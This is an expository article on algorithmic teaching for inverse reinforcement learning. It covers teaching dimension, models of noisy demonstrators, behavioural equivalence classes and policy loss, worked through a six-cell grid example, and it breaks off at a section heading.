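# How few demonstrations can teach a reward function: algorithmic teaching and inverse reinforcement learning

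## Learning a reward from demonstrations, seen from the teacher's side

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. It represents that goal as a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. A teacher can give an IRL learner demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions that serve as examples of good behaviour. Algorithmic teaching, a branch of learning theory, studies how few examples a learner needs when a teacher who already knows the answer chooses them well. The field had dealt only with classification until Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied which demonstrations would best teach a reward function to an IRL learner.

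In the opening example, a teacher uses a small road map to show that an agent should prefer green areas on its way to a target. The demonstration can start at A, B or C. From A, the best route follows a green road, which makes the preference visible. From B, the best route reveals nothing. From C, it reveals only a preference between roads of different lengths. The agent does exactly what it should in all three demonstrations, but its reasonable alternatives differ. A watcher learns about a preference only when it determines which of those alternatives the agent chooses.

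### The environment and the reward

Most work on the problem describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a typical example, a 128-by-128 grid on which an agent tries to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time the move fails and the agent makes a random move instead.

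A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability to each action, in every state. The value of a policy at a state s, V(s), is the expected discounted total reward when the agent starts in s and follows the policy. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the same total when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state.

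Abbeel and Ng divided their grid of 16,384 squares into 64 blocks and let the reward depend only on the block, so there are 64 numbers to learn instead of 16,384. This is a special case of a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and w is a list of weights for how much each feature matters. For a car, the features could include whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. Learning the reward then means learning w.

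Linearity also gives the value of a policy a simple form:

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(s)

The weights are constants, so they come out of the sum and the expectation. This leaves μ(s), the vector of feature counts, which gives the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent starts in s and follows the policy. Similarly, Q(s,a) = w·μ(s,a), where μ(s,a) gives the feature counts when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore earn the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

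Assuming a linear reward is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be any nonlinear functions of the state, as Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Assuming that the learner has the right features is more demanding. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the features miss part of the true reward, their method's loss is proportional to the largest error in the reward, so the loss is small only when the omission is small. Linear rewards over known features are still the standard assumption in 2026, for instance in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026).

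### What a learner can infer from one action

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The advantage of recovering the reward over copying the behaviour is that the reward still applies when circumstances change. Traffic is different on every drive, so a car that retraced an expert's path down the highway would soon be unsafe.

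The inference itself rests on one step. If the teacher takes action a in state s, and the teacher acts optimally, then a must be at least as good there as every alternative b:

Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,b), and therefore w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

The second form is a linear inequality on the weights. It is called a half-space constraint because it keeps only the weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. A demonstration yields one constraint for each state it visits and each action the teacher did not choose there. Many of these constraints are redundant. The true w satisfies them all, but so do other weights, including w = 0, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal.

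Brown and Niekum work through a case small enough to check by hand. Take a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the goal, where the journey ends. The top middle cell is grey and the rest are white, with weight w₀ for a white cell and w₁ for a grey one, and γ = 0.9. A teacher who starts in the top right cell can reach the goal in two steps through the grey cell or in four steps around it, and goes around. The learner concludes that

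w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

which simplifies to (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. Other passed-over actions, such as bumping into the edge of the grid to linger, show that w₀ cannot be positive. Entering the grey cell must therefore cost at least 2.539 times as much as entering a white one. Now let the teacher start in the cell directly below the grey one. Both ways to the goal take two steps, and the teacher's choice of the white one shows only that w₀ ≥ w₁. Grey might be disastrous or exactly as good as white. This is the road map again with numbers attached: the first start is informative because the detour is expensive and the teacher takes it anyway.

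The feature counts in these inequalities depend on what the agent does after its first action. The teacher has the optimal policy and can compute them directly. A learner who does not yet have that policy must take a candidate w, solve for the best behaviour under it, and check whether the demonstrated action is optimal. The two procedures rule out the same weights once the demonstrations cover every state, but may rule out different weights when the demonstrations cover only some states.

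### Demonstrators who make mistakes

People do not always take the best action, and a learner who treats every action as optimal will draw false conclusions from the slips. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hard inequality with a probability. In the notation that later work mostly uses, their demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

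P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

where Q* is the Q-value when the agent behaves optimally after the first action, and the sum runs over all the available actions. This is the Boltzmann model, after a distribution of the same shape in physics. The number β is the rationality parameter. Suppose there are two actions and one is better by a single unit of Q-value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks between them by coin toss; at β = 1 the better action wins 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. The learner starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and multiplies in the probability of each action it sees. Rewards that explain the behaviour badly lose weight, but as long as β is finite none drops out altogether.

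The formula approaches the hard inequality as β grows. Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by the numerator gives P(a | s) = 1 / Σ_b exp(β(Q*(s,b) − Q*(s,a))). If some action b has a higher Q* than a under a candidate reward, its term in the sum grows without limit and the probability of a goes to zero. If no action does, the probability approaches one divided by the number of actions tied for best. Brown and Niekum use this limit, which they call the assumption of error-free demonstrations, to show that Bayesian IRL and two related methods enforce the half-space constraints. Most results on teaching rewards make this assumption. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still makes it, for both demonstrations and other kinds of feedback.

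Assuming that the teacher never errs is a strong and risky assumption. A single slip can produce a false inequality that excludes the true reward, and no later demonstration can bring that reward back. In simulations from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a learner that overestimated β, the human's level of rationality, inferred rewards poorly when the simulated human was error-prone. Underestimating β was safer. If the human never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever finite β the learner assumes.

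If the demonstrator is perfect, observing one action in each state is enough to determine an optimal policy (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), so a teacher wants to know how far below one observation per state they can go. With a noisy demonstrator, observing the same state again gives new information, and the number of observations needed depends on β and on how sure the learner has to be. Noise can also help the learner, because how often a demonstrator chooses the worse action indicates how much worse it is, which a perfect demonstrator's choices never show.

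The Boltzmann model is limited too, because it describes only random mistakes, which become rarer the more reward they lose. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, but also models short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion, which push behaviour in a consistent direction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same formula to fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of model outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard RLHF methods also treat β as one fixed number for all feedback.

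### Who knows what, and who picks the examples

In the basic teaching problem, the teacher knows the reward weights w and can therefore compute the optimal policy. The learner knows the MDP's states, actions, transitions, discount factor and features, and lacks only the weights. Every demonstration must be optimal, so the teacher can choose only where to start and, if several routes are equally good, which of them to take.

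A teacher who has the reward weights w as a list of numbers could simply send the list. Demonstrations are useful when the teacher can act well but can't write the weights down. Abbeel and Ng, for example, say that they drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. A teacher in that position can't run an algorithm that takes w as input, so the computed minimum is best read as a property of the task, the least demonstration it requires. Whether human teachers would come close to that minimum is an empirical question.

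*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of learning on a toy problem that clearly shows the value of choosing examples. The learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Points below the threshold are labeled 0 and points above it are labeled 1.

- In passive learning the examples arrive at random. The learner has to wait until points happen to fall close to the threshold on both sides, which takes on the order of a thousand examples.
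- In active learning the learner picks a point and asks for its label. It can halve the interval with each question, and about ten questions are enough.
- In teaching, the teacher knows the threshold and presents two points, one just below it and one just above. Two examples suffice, and they would still suffice if the required precision were a thousand times finer.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives general rates for passive and active learning. To reach an error of ε, passive learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε examples, and active learning needs on the order of log(1/ε).

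IRL has all three versions. Abbeel and Ng's learner is passive and watches whatever trajectories the expert produces. With k features, a tolerated shortfall of ε in return and a permitted failure probability of δ, they prove that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough. For ten features, γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 0.5 on a scale where returns can reach 10, and 95% confidence, this is roughly 48,000 trajectories. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough, but it suggests how many demonstrations a learner may need when nobody selects them.

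Active IRL dates from 2009, when Lopes, Melo and Montesano let the learner ask the expert what to do in a state it chose. In the version that Bajgar and colleagues study, the learner picks a starting state and the expert demonstrates a whole trajectory from it. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment's dynamics, as a robotics lab might change an object's friction or mass before asking a skilled operator for another demonstration. Their learner reached equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines.

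An active learner still has to guess which demonstrations will be informative, and it can guess badly. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All actions in the jail have the same value, so a Boltzmann demonstrator picks among them at random. An earlier method, which asked for demonstrations wherever the expert's actions were hardest to predict, could keep asking about the jail forever and learn nothing, whereas a teacher who knows the reward would never start a demonstration there.

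This advantage makes optimal teaching a benchmark for the other two. Suppose an active learner has asked enough questions to be certain of the optimal policy. A teacher could have presented the same questions and answers unprompted, and the learner would have been just as certain. The smallest sufficient teaching set is therefore never larger than the set of questions the best active learner needs, so Brown and Niekum use its size as a lower bound for active IRL.

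## Teaching dimension: the fewest examples that single out a target

How small a teaching set can be depends on what it has to achieve. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) answers this question exactly for classification, where each example is an item with a yes-or-no label and the learner has to predict the label of every item.

Let X be the set of items and H the set of hypotheses the learner considers. Each hypothesis labels every item in X, and one of them, h*, is the target. The teacher picks items and labels each one according to h*.

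- The version space of a set of examples D consists of the hypotheses that agree with every label in D: VS(D) = {h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D}.
- D is a teaching set for h* if VS(D) = {h*}, so that the target is the only hypothesis left.
- The teaching dimension of h*, TD(h*), is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of the class, TD(H), is the largest TD(h) of any h in H, so the hardest target determines it.

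Under these definitions, a lesson must work for every learner who never contradicts the examples. Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude prearranged codes, in which the teacher's choice of items identifies the target and the labels don't matter. Definitions that let the learner assume the teacher is helpful require fewer examples.

Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, independently reached much the same idea. They call a teaching set a "key", and they call a class teachable by examples if every target has a key whose size grows at most polynomially with the length of the items in bits.

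### Thresholds and conjunctions

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the definitions with a threshold on the integers from 1 to 10. An integer is labeled positive if it is at least θ and negative otherwise, where θ can be any integer from 1 to 11. To teach θ = 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative, which rules out thresholds 1 to 8, and that 9 is positive, which rules out 10 and 11. The thresholds at the two ends need only one example each. The class therefore has teaching dimension 2, and it would still be 2 on the integers from 1 to a million.

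Two examples can locate a threshold between 0 and 1 if they are close together, with one on each side of it. Two points drawn uniformly at random would fall on opposite sides of the threshold and within 0.001 of each other only about once in a million tries.

A conjunction is a rule that requires several features to have particular values. With n yes-or-no features, a conjunction can require each feature to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it, which makes 3ⁿ possible rules. Goldman and Kearns prove that a conjunction with r relevant features has teaching dimension min(r + 2, n + 1). In their example there are five features, and the target requires the first to be 0, the second to be 1 and the fifth to be 1. The teacher shows five items:

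| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| 01001 | positive |
| 01111 | positive |
| 11001 | negative |
| 00001 | negative |
| 01000 | negative |

The two positive items differ in the third and fourth features, so neither feature matters. They agree on the other three, so the learner knows what value each of those must have if it matters. Each negative item differs from the first positive one in a single feature, so that feature must be responsible for the change of label, and the five examples together rule out all but one of the 243 conjunctions.

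No shorter lesson works. If there is an irrelevant feature, a single positive item can't show that it is irrelevant. If there are only r − 1 negative items, the learner can explain each by one relevant feature and still leave out at least one relevant feature. When all n features matter, the lesson needs only one positive item, for a total of n + 1 examples. Irrelevant features add only one example to the lesson, however many there are. With three relevant features among a thousand, two positive items show that the other 997 are irrelevant, and the lesson has five examples.

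### A class that is easy to learn and hard to teach

Now take a class of n + 1 hypotheses over n points. It contains n singletons, each of which labels a different point positive and the rest negative, and the empty set, which labels every point negative. Teaching a singleton takes one example, its positive point. Teaching the empty set takes n examples, because every example is negative and rules out only the singleton that contains that point. No class of n + 1 hypotheses can require more than n examples, because a teacher can always rule out the n wrong hypotheses one at a time.

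Learning theorists usually measure how hard a class is to learn by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every labeling of those points, some hypothesis in the class produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Together with the accuracy and confidence required, it determines how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right. The class consisting of the singletons and the empty set has VC dimension 1, because its hypotheses can label any one point either way, but none of them labels two points positive.

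Learning from random examples is therefore quick. Suppose the learner guesses the empty set until it sees a positive point. After 59 random examples, there is at least a 95% chance that its guess will be wrong on no more than 5% of future draws, whether there are a hundred points or a billion. This is because the learner has very probably seen the positive point unless that point is rare, in which case missing it causes few errors. A teacher, however, needs a billion examples to teach the empty set on a billion points.

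Shinohara and Miyano, who built a similar class out of strings of bits, concluded that natural examples are more valuable there than any polynomial number of examples a teacher selects. That is true only because the teacher is held to a stricter standard. A learner with random examples may be slightly wrong, but the teacher must convey the target exactly. The teacher must also succeed with a learner who has seen that every point but one is negative and still guesses that the last is positive. Dropping either requirement removes the difficulty. If there are at least 20 equally common points, every hypothesis in the class differs from the empty set on at most 5% of them, so a learner allowed that much error can guess the empty set without being taught. And a learner who assumes the empty set until shown otherwise needs no examples to learn it exactly.

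The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns construct a class in which every hypothesis has a private item that it alone labels positive, plus some shared items whose labels give the hypothesis's number in binary. With 1,024 hypotheses, there are ten shared items. The class shatters them, so its VC dimension is 10, but the target's private item is enough to teach it.

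A single hypothesis can determine the teaching dimension of a whole class. The class containing the empty set and the n singletons has teaching dimension n, but removing the empty set lowers it to 1, whereas removing one hypothesis never lowers the VC dimension by more than one. The average over targets changes less in this case, since it is just under two examples per target even with the empty set included, but a low VC dimension does not guarantee a low average in general. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) reports that it is still an open problem what a low VC dimension guarantees for the easiest target in a class.

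### Why the smallest teaching set is hard to find

An optimal teaching set rules out every wrong hypothesis with as few items as possible. Finding one is a set cover problem, where the goal is to pick the fewest sets that together contain every required object. Here the objects are the |H| − 1 wrong hypotheses, and each item in X corresponds to the set of wrong hypotheses that disagree with the target on that item. In the threshold example, item 8 covers eight of the ten wrong hypotheses and item 9 covers the other two.

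The translation also works in reverse. Given any set cover problem, each set becomes an item, and each object becomes a hypothesis that labels positive exactly those items whose sets contain it. The target is the empty set, which labels every item negative. A fast method for finding optimal teaching sets would therefore solve set cover fast. But set cover is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and finding one would prove that P = NP. Goldman and Kearns note that finding an optimal teaching set remains NP-hard even if each item is positive under at most three hypotheses.

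At each step, a greedy teacher picks the item that rules out the most remaining hypotheses. This is fast but can miss the smallest teaching set. Suppose there are six wrong hypotheses, A to F. One item rules out A, B and C, a second rules out D, E and F, and a third rules out A, B, D and E. The greedy teacher starts with the third, which leaves C and F, and then needs both other items, although those two alone would have been enough. Shinohara and Miyano show that a greedy teaching set is at most ln|H| + 1 times the optimal size, which is a factor of about eight for a thousand hypotheses.

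Finding an optimal teaching set is NP-hard for arbitrary classes, but many natural classes have enough structure to avoid this hardness. For conjunctions, the recipe above produces an optimal teaching set directly. Goldman and Kearns asked whether the problem is hard for any natural class, and Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that it is hard for the class of regions where two linear inequalities both hold. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) gives algorithms for finding the best teaching set for learners who reason imperfectly, with running times that match the lower bounds from standard complexity assumptions.

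### Learners that follow a fixed rule

If the threshold can be any real number, exact teaching in the sense of Goldman and Kearns is impossible. Any finite set of examples leaves a gap between the largest negative point and the smallest positive one, and every threshold in that gap fits the examples. Every target therefore has infinite teaching dimension. Reward weights are also real numbers, and the same obstacle arises in teaching them.

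Most learning algorithms, though, do not keep a version space. They fit one model by a fixed rule, and a teacher who knows the rule can choose examples to suit it. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, which for a threshold on a line is the midpoint between them. To teach an SVM a threshold of exactly 0.5, the teacher can label 0.2 negative and 0.8 positive. Given the same two examples, a learner that may choose any consistent hypothesis could still pick 0.3.

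Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, posed the general problem: given a learning algorithm A and a target model, find the best training set. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* writes one version of it as

minimise cost(D) subject to risk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = A(D)

The risk measures how far the learner's model θ̂ is from what the teacher wants. The cost can be the number of examples or the effort they take. Zhu minimises a weighted sum of the two instead of setting a limit on the risk. Teaching dimension is the special case in which A returns the version space, the cost counts examples, and the risk is zero if only the target remains in that space and infinite otherwise. The problem has two levels because the teacher must work out what the learner would infer from a training set in order to judge it. It is NP-hard in general.

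The algorithm A can also be a model of a human learner. In an experiment that Zhu reports, people learned to sort items by which side of a threshold they fell on. Those who trained on a computed set got 72.5% of the test items right, compared with 69.8% for those who trained on a random sample. The difference is statistically significant but far smaller than the differences in the theory.

Liu and Zhu work out exact counts for linear learners, which choose weights θ to minimise

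Σ loss(x·θ, y) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The second term, the regulariser, shrinks the weights toward zero, and λ sets how strongly. In ridge regression, where the loss is half the squared error, a learner with one weight and one example arrives at θ̂ = xy/(x² + λ). Let the target be θ* = 1, with λ = 1 and x = 1. The true label, y = 1, gives θ̂ = 1/2. The teacher has to exaggerate the label to y = 2, which gives θ̂ = 1. One example is enough only because its label is false. With true labels some shrinkage always remains, so no finite number of examples reaches the target. The teacher must also know λ, since at λ = 2 the same example gives 2/3. A teacher whose demonstrations must all be optimal cannot exaggerate in this way.

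For an SVM, the number of examples needed depends on λ‖θ*‖², where λ is the regularisation strength and θ* is the target weight vector. At the solution, the examples must balance the regulariser, so λ‖θ*‖² equals a sum with one term for each example. The SVM's loss stops falling once an example is classified with enough margin, which caps each term at 1. The teacher therefore needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples, and Liu and Zhu show that this number, rounded up, is enough. In logistic regression the cap is about 0.2785. If λ‖θ*‖² = 10, an SVM needs 10 examples and logistic regression needs 36. All of them can be copies of one item, so the teaching set need not resemble a random sample.

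| What the teacher must convey | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no offset | 1 | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785⌉ |
| Exact weights and offset | 2 | 2⌈λ‖θ*‖²/2⌉ | 2⌈λ‖θ*‖²/0.557⌉ |
| Decision boundary only, no offset | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary only, with offset | – | 2 | 2 |

⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and ‖θ*‖ leaves out the offset, a constant that the learner adds to x·θ and does not regularise. The formulas for exact weights and offset may be one example too high, because Liu and Zhu's upper and lower bounds can differ by one. The counts in the last two rows are low because multiplying all the weights (and the offset) by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so the teacher can aim for a version of the target small enough that the regulariser has little effect. None of the counts depends on the number of features d, whereas the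 VC dimension of linear boundaries with an offset is d + 1.

An additional true example never hurts a version-space learner, since it can only remove wrong hypotheses, but it can hurt a learner that picks its hypothesis by a fixed rule. In *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018) had a teacher choose items from a random sample to give to a logistic or ridge regression learner. The learner did far better with the chosen items than with the whole sample, and in some cases the teacher chose fewer items than there were weights to learn.

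## What it means to have taught a reward

Teaching a classification rule is finished when the target is the only hypothesis left. Demonstrations can never single out one reward function, because infinitely many reward functions, including the zero reward, make the same behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this ambiguity as a fundamental complication for IRL.

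Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid, with its white goal in the top left corner and the grey cell beside it, shows what else remains undetermined. Suppose the teacher's weights are w₀ = −1 for white and w₁ = −20 for grey, with γ = 0.9 as before. From the top right corner, the path through the grey cell has a discounted return of −(1 + 0.9·20 + 0.81·1) = −19.81. The path along the bottom row has a discounted return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ −4.10, so the agent takes the bottom row.

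Multiplying both weights by the same positive number multiplies each route's total reward by that number, so the agent still walks around. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the choice either. It gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is zero at the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole journey, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, because whatever the agent gains from the next state's potential on one step, it loses on the following step. If the top right corner has potential 5, the total reward of both routes from there falls by 5, so the better route stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any change beyond scaling and shaping may alter it unless more is known about the environment.

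Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if the process never ends. On the grid, though, a journey ends at the goal, so a constant penalty adds up to more on a long route than on a short one. Subtracting 12 from every cell's reward makes the weights −13 and −32. The route across the grey cell then has a penalty of 52.3 and the route around it has a penalty of 53.2, so the agent now crosses.

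### How much of the reward has to be right

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Whether teaching has succeeded therefore depends on what the learner will do with the reward.

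The least demanding goal is for the learner to behave optimally in the environment where it was taught. On the grid, a learner that infers rewards of −1 for white cells and −3 for grey achieves this. It underestimates the penalty for grey almost sevenfold, but it walks around the grey cell as the teacher does.

A more demanding goal is for the learner to rank all policies as the teacher does, including the bad ones. The same learner fails to do this. Staying in the top right corner forever has a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Crossing the grey cell has a return of −19.81 under the teacher's weights, so the teacher prefers to stay, but only −4.51 under the learner's weights, so the learner prefers to cross. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that unless an environment has a single state and two actions, some pair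 of reward functions has the same optimal policies but ranks the other policies differently. Two reward functions give the same ranking only if they differ by scaling, by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The ranking matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues note, reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to reach the best policy.

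Noisy demonstrations can convey the ranking, though perfect ones usually can't. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, and so takes every action with some probability. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The agent's action probabilities determine n(k − 1) of them, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The other n, one for each state, remain free, but they play the same role as the potentials in shaping and don't affect the ranking. With six states and four actions, the learner can determine 18 of the 24 numbers.

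This works only if the learner has the right model of the noise. Skalse and Abate show that a learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator is sure to recover the ranking only if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann, although the learner may have the wrong value of β. The same learner will recover the optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A teacher who wants to convey only optimal behaviour can therefore be noisy in many more ways.

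The most demanding goal is for the learner to behave correctly in new environments. If the bottom middle cell of the grid is blocked, the agent can no longer walk around the grey. The teacher would now rather stay in the corner, while the learner with a grey weight of −3 crosses the grey and loses 9.81 by the teacher's weights. The teacher and learner, who had disagreed only about two bad policies, now disagree about what to do. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some of this ambiguity, so they teach across several.

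Brown and Niekum aim for optimal behaviour in a single known environment. That target is sensible for a robot that has to do one job in one place, but too weak for finding out what somebody wants. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. In imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the learner imitate, but a learner trying to understand the demonstrator has to get them right.

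### The behavioural equivalence class

The behavioural equivalence class of a policy π, written BEC(π), is the set of all weight vectors under which π is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* first described this set.

A policy is optimal if no single change of action, in any state, would improve it. BEC(π) is therefore the set of weights w that satisfy the half-space constraint w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0 for every state s, every action a that π takes there, and every alternative b.

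A set of demonstrations D also has a behavioural equivalence class, BEC(D | π), defined in the same way but using only the pairs (s,a) that occur in D. Fewer constraints exclude fewer weights, so BEC(D | π) always contains BEC(π), and each new demonstration either shrinks BEC(D | π) or leaves it unchanged. D is a teaching set when the two classes are equal.

All the boundaries pass through the origin, so the class is a cone. If it contains w, it also contains 2w and w/100, and it always contains zero. It excludes most shaped rewards, because a shaped reward generally depends on where the agent is going as well as where it is, and a learner with one weight for each colour cannot represent that. The choice of features leaves much less for the demonstrations to teach, because the learner knows before the first one that only colour matters.

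### The six-cell grid in full

To find the class for the grid, we start with the feature counts under the optimal policy. Each row below is the cell's colour plus 0.9 times the row for the next cell on the way to the goal.

| Cell | Optimal move | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | – | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | up | 1.9 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | left | 2.71 | 0 |
| Bottom right | left | 3.439 | 0 |
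| Top right | down | 4.0951 | 0 |
| Grey | left | 0.9 | 1 |

The most informative comparison is in the top right corner, where the agent goes down but could have gone left. Going down gives a white count of 3.439 and a grey count of 0, while going left gives 0.9 and 1. The difference gives 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁, the same constraint already derived from the two routes.

There are five cells in which the agent has to move, with three alternatives in each, so there are 15 constraints. In 12 of them neither the optimal move nor the alternative enters the grey cell. These all reduce to w₀ ≤ 0, because a positive white weight would make it worth the agent's while to linger. The other three are 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ from the top right corner, w₀ ≥ w₁ from the bottom middle cell, and 0.1w₀ ≥ w₁ from the grey cell itself, where the agent could bump against the edge of the grid and stay. Once w₀ ≤ 0, the first of these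 implies the other two. The whole class is therefore

w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀

Each demonstration starts in one cell and provides the constraints for the cells along its route. Fixing the white weight at −1 makes it easy to compare which reward weights the demonstrations still allow.

| Start of the demonstration | Grey weights still possible |
|---|---|
| Top right | −2.539 or lower |
| Bottom right | −1 or lower |
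| Bottom middle | −1 or lower |
| Grey | −0.1 or lower |
| Bottom left | any |

One demonstration from the top right corner yields the whole class, so it is an optimal teaching set of size one. After a demonstration from the bottom middle cell, a learner may still give the two colours equal weights and take the shortest route to the goal. From the top right corner, the shortest route crosses the grey cell and earns 15.7 less reward, by the teacher's weights, than walking around it. Starting one cell to the right of the bottom middle makes the demonstration longer but teaches nothing new.

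The last row of the table holds for a learner who uses the half-space constraints. A learner who solves for the best behaviour under each candidate w can infer more. If grey's weight, w₁, were positive, the agent would do best to walk to the grey cell and stay there forever. The agent went to the goal, so w₁ cannot be positive.

### Policy loss, and what happens on the boundary

Brown and Niekum measure success by policy loss. If w* is the teacher's weight vector and ŵ the learner's,

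Loss(w*, ŵ) = w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂))

where π* is optimal under w*, π̂ is optimal under ŵ, and μ(π) gives the feature counts of policy π from the environment's starting states. This is the return that the learner forgoes, measured by the teacher's reward. The teaching problem is then to find the smallest set of demonstrations after which the loss is at most ε, with ε = 0 for exact teaching.

Comparing the weights themselves would give a very different result. The learner with a grey weight of −3 is off by 17 and loses nothing. A learner with a grey weight of −2.5 is off by 17.5, but it crosses the grey cell from the top right corner and loses 15.7.

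Brown and Niekum state that policy loss is zero if ŵ lies in the behavioural equivalence class BEC(π*) and the reward it defines is not the same in every state. A teacher who has conveyed the class would then have nothing more to do. Brown and Niekum derive this proposition from the definition of the class, but the definition guarantees only that π* is *an* optimal policy under ŵ. Other policies may also be optimal under ŵ but do much worse under the teacher's own reward.

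The grid has such a case. Suppose the learner's weights are 0 for white and −1 for grey. They satisfy both constraints, and the reward is not constant. But white cells now carry no penalty, so every route that avoids grey is optimal, including one that never reaches the goal. Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy chooses with equal probability among tied actions. A learner who does so from the top right corner wanders among the white cells and loses 8.8 on average by the teacher's weights, when it could have lost only 4.1. So the proposition, which is true inside the class, can fail on its boundary. The same problem occurs at the other edge of the class, where the weights are −1 and −2.539. Going around and going through are tied there, and a learner who chooses between them with equal probability loses 7.9 on average.

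Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) noticed the problem in *Value Alignment Verification* while designing tests for robots that already have a reward function. They point out that the class of a small white and grey grid includes both the zero reward and the reward with free white cells, although both permit behaviour that the human would reject. Their stricter criterion requires every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward to be optimal under the human's. To guarantee this, they replace ≥ with > wherever the human's reward makes one action optimal and the other not. On the six-cell grid the conditions become w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀, which exclude both edges and the zero reward.

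A teacher can't enforce the strict version just by demonstrating optimal actions. Each demonstration shows only that the alternatives are no better than the chosen action, so they could still be equally good. If the learner also knows that the teacher would eventually take every optimal action, it can infer that an action that never appears is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour determines the full set of optimal policies only under this assumption.

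The risk of choosing a reward that leaves policies tied depends on how the learner picks from the class. A learner that draws weights at random from the grid's wedge has no chance of landing exactly on an edge. Ng and Russell's original method, as Cao and colleagues describe it, looks for the reward that most clearly separates the optimal policy from the others, which also favours rewards away from ties. The risk is greatest for a learner that accepts the first reward that satisfies the constraints, because a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them.

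## Algorithms that find the smallest set of demonstrations

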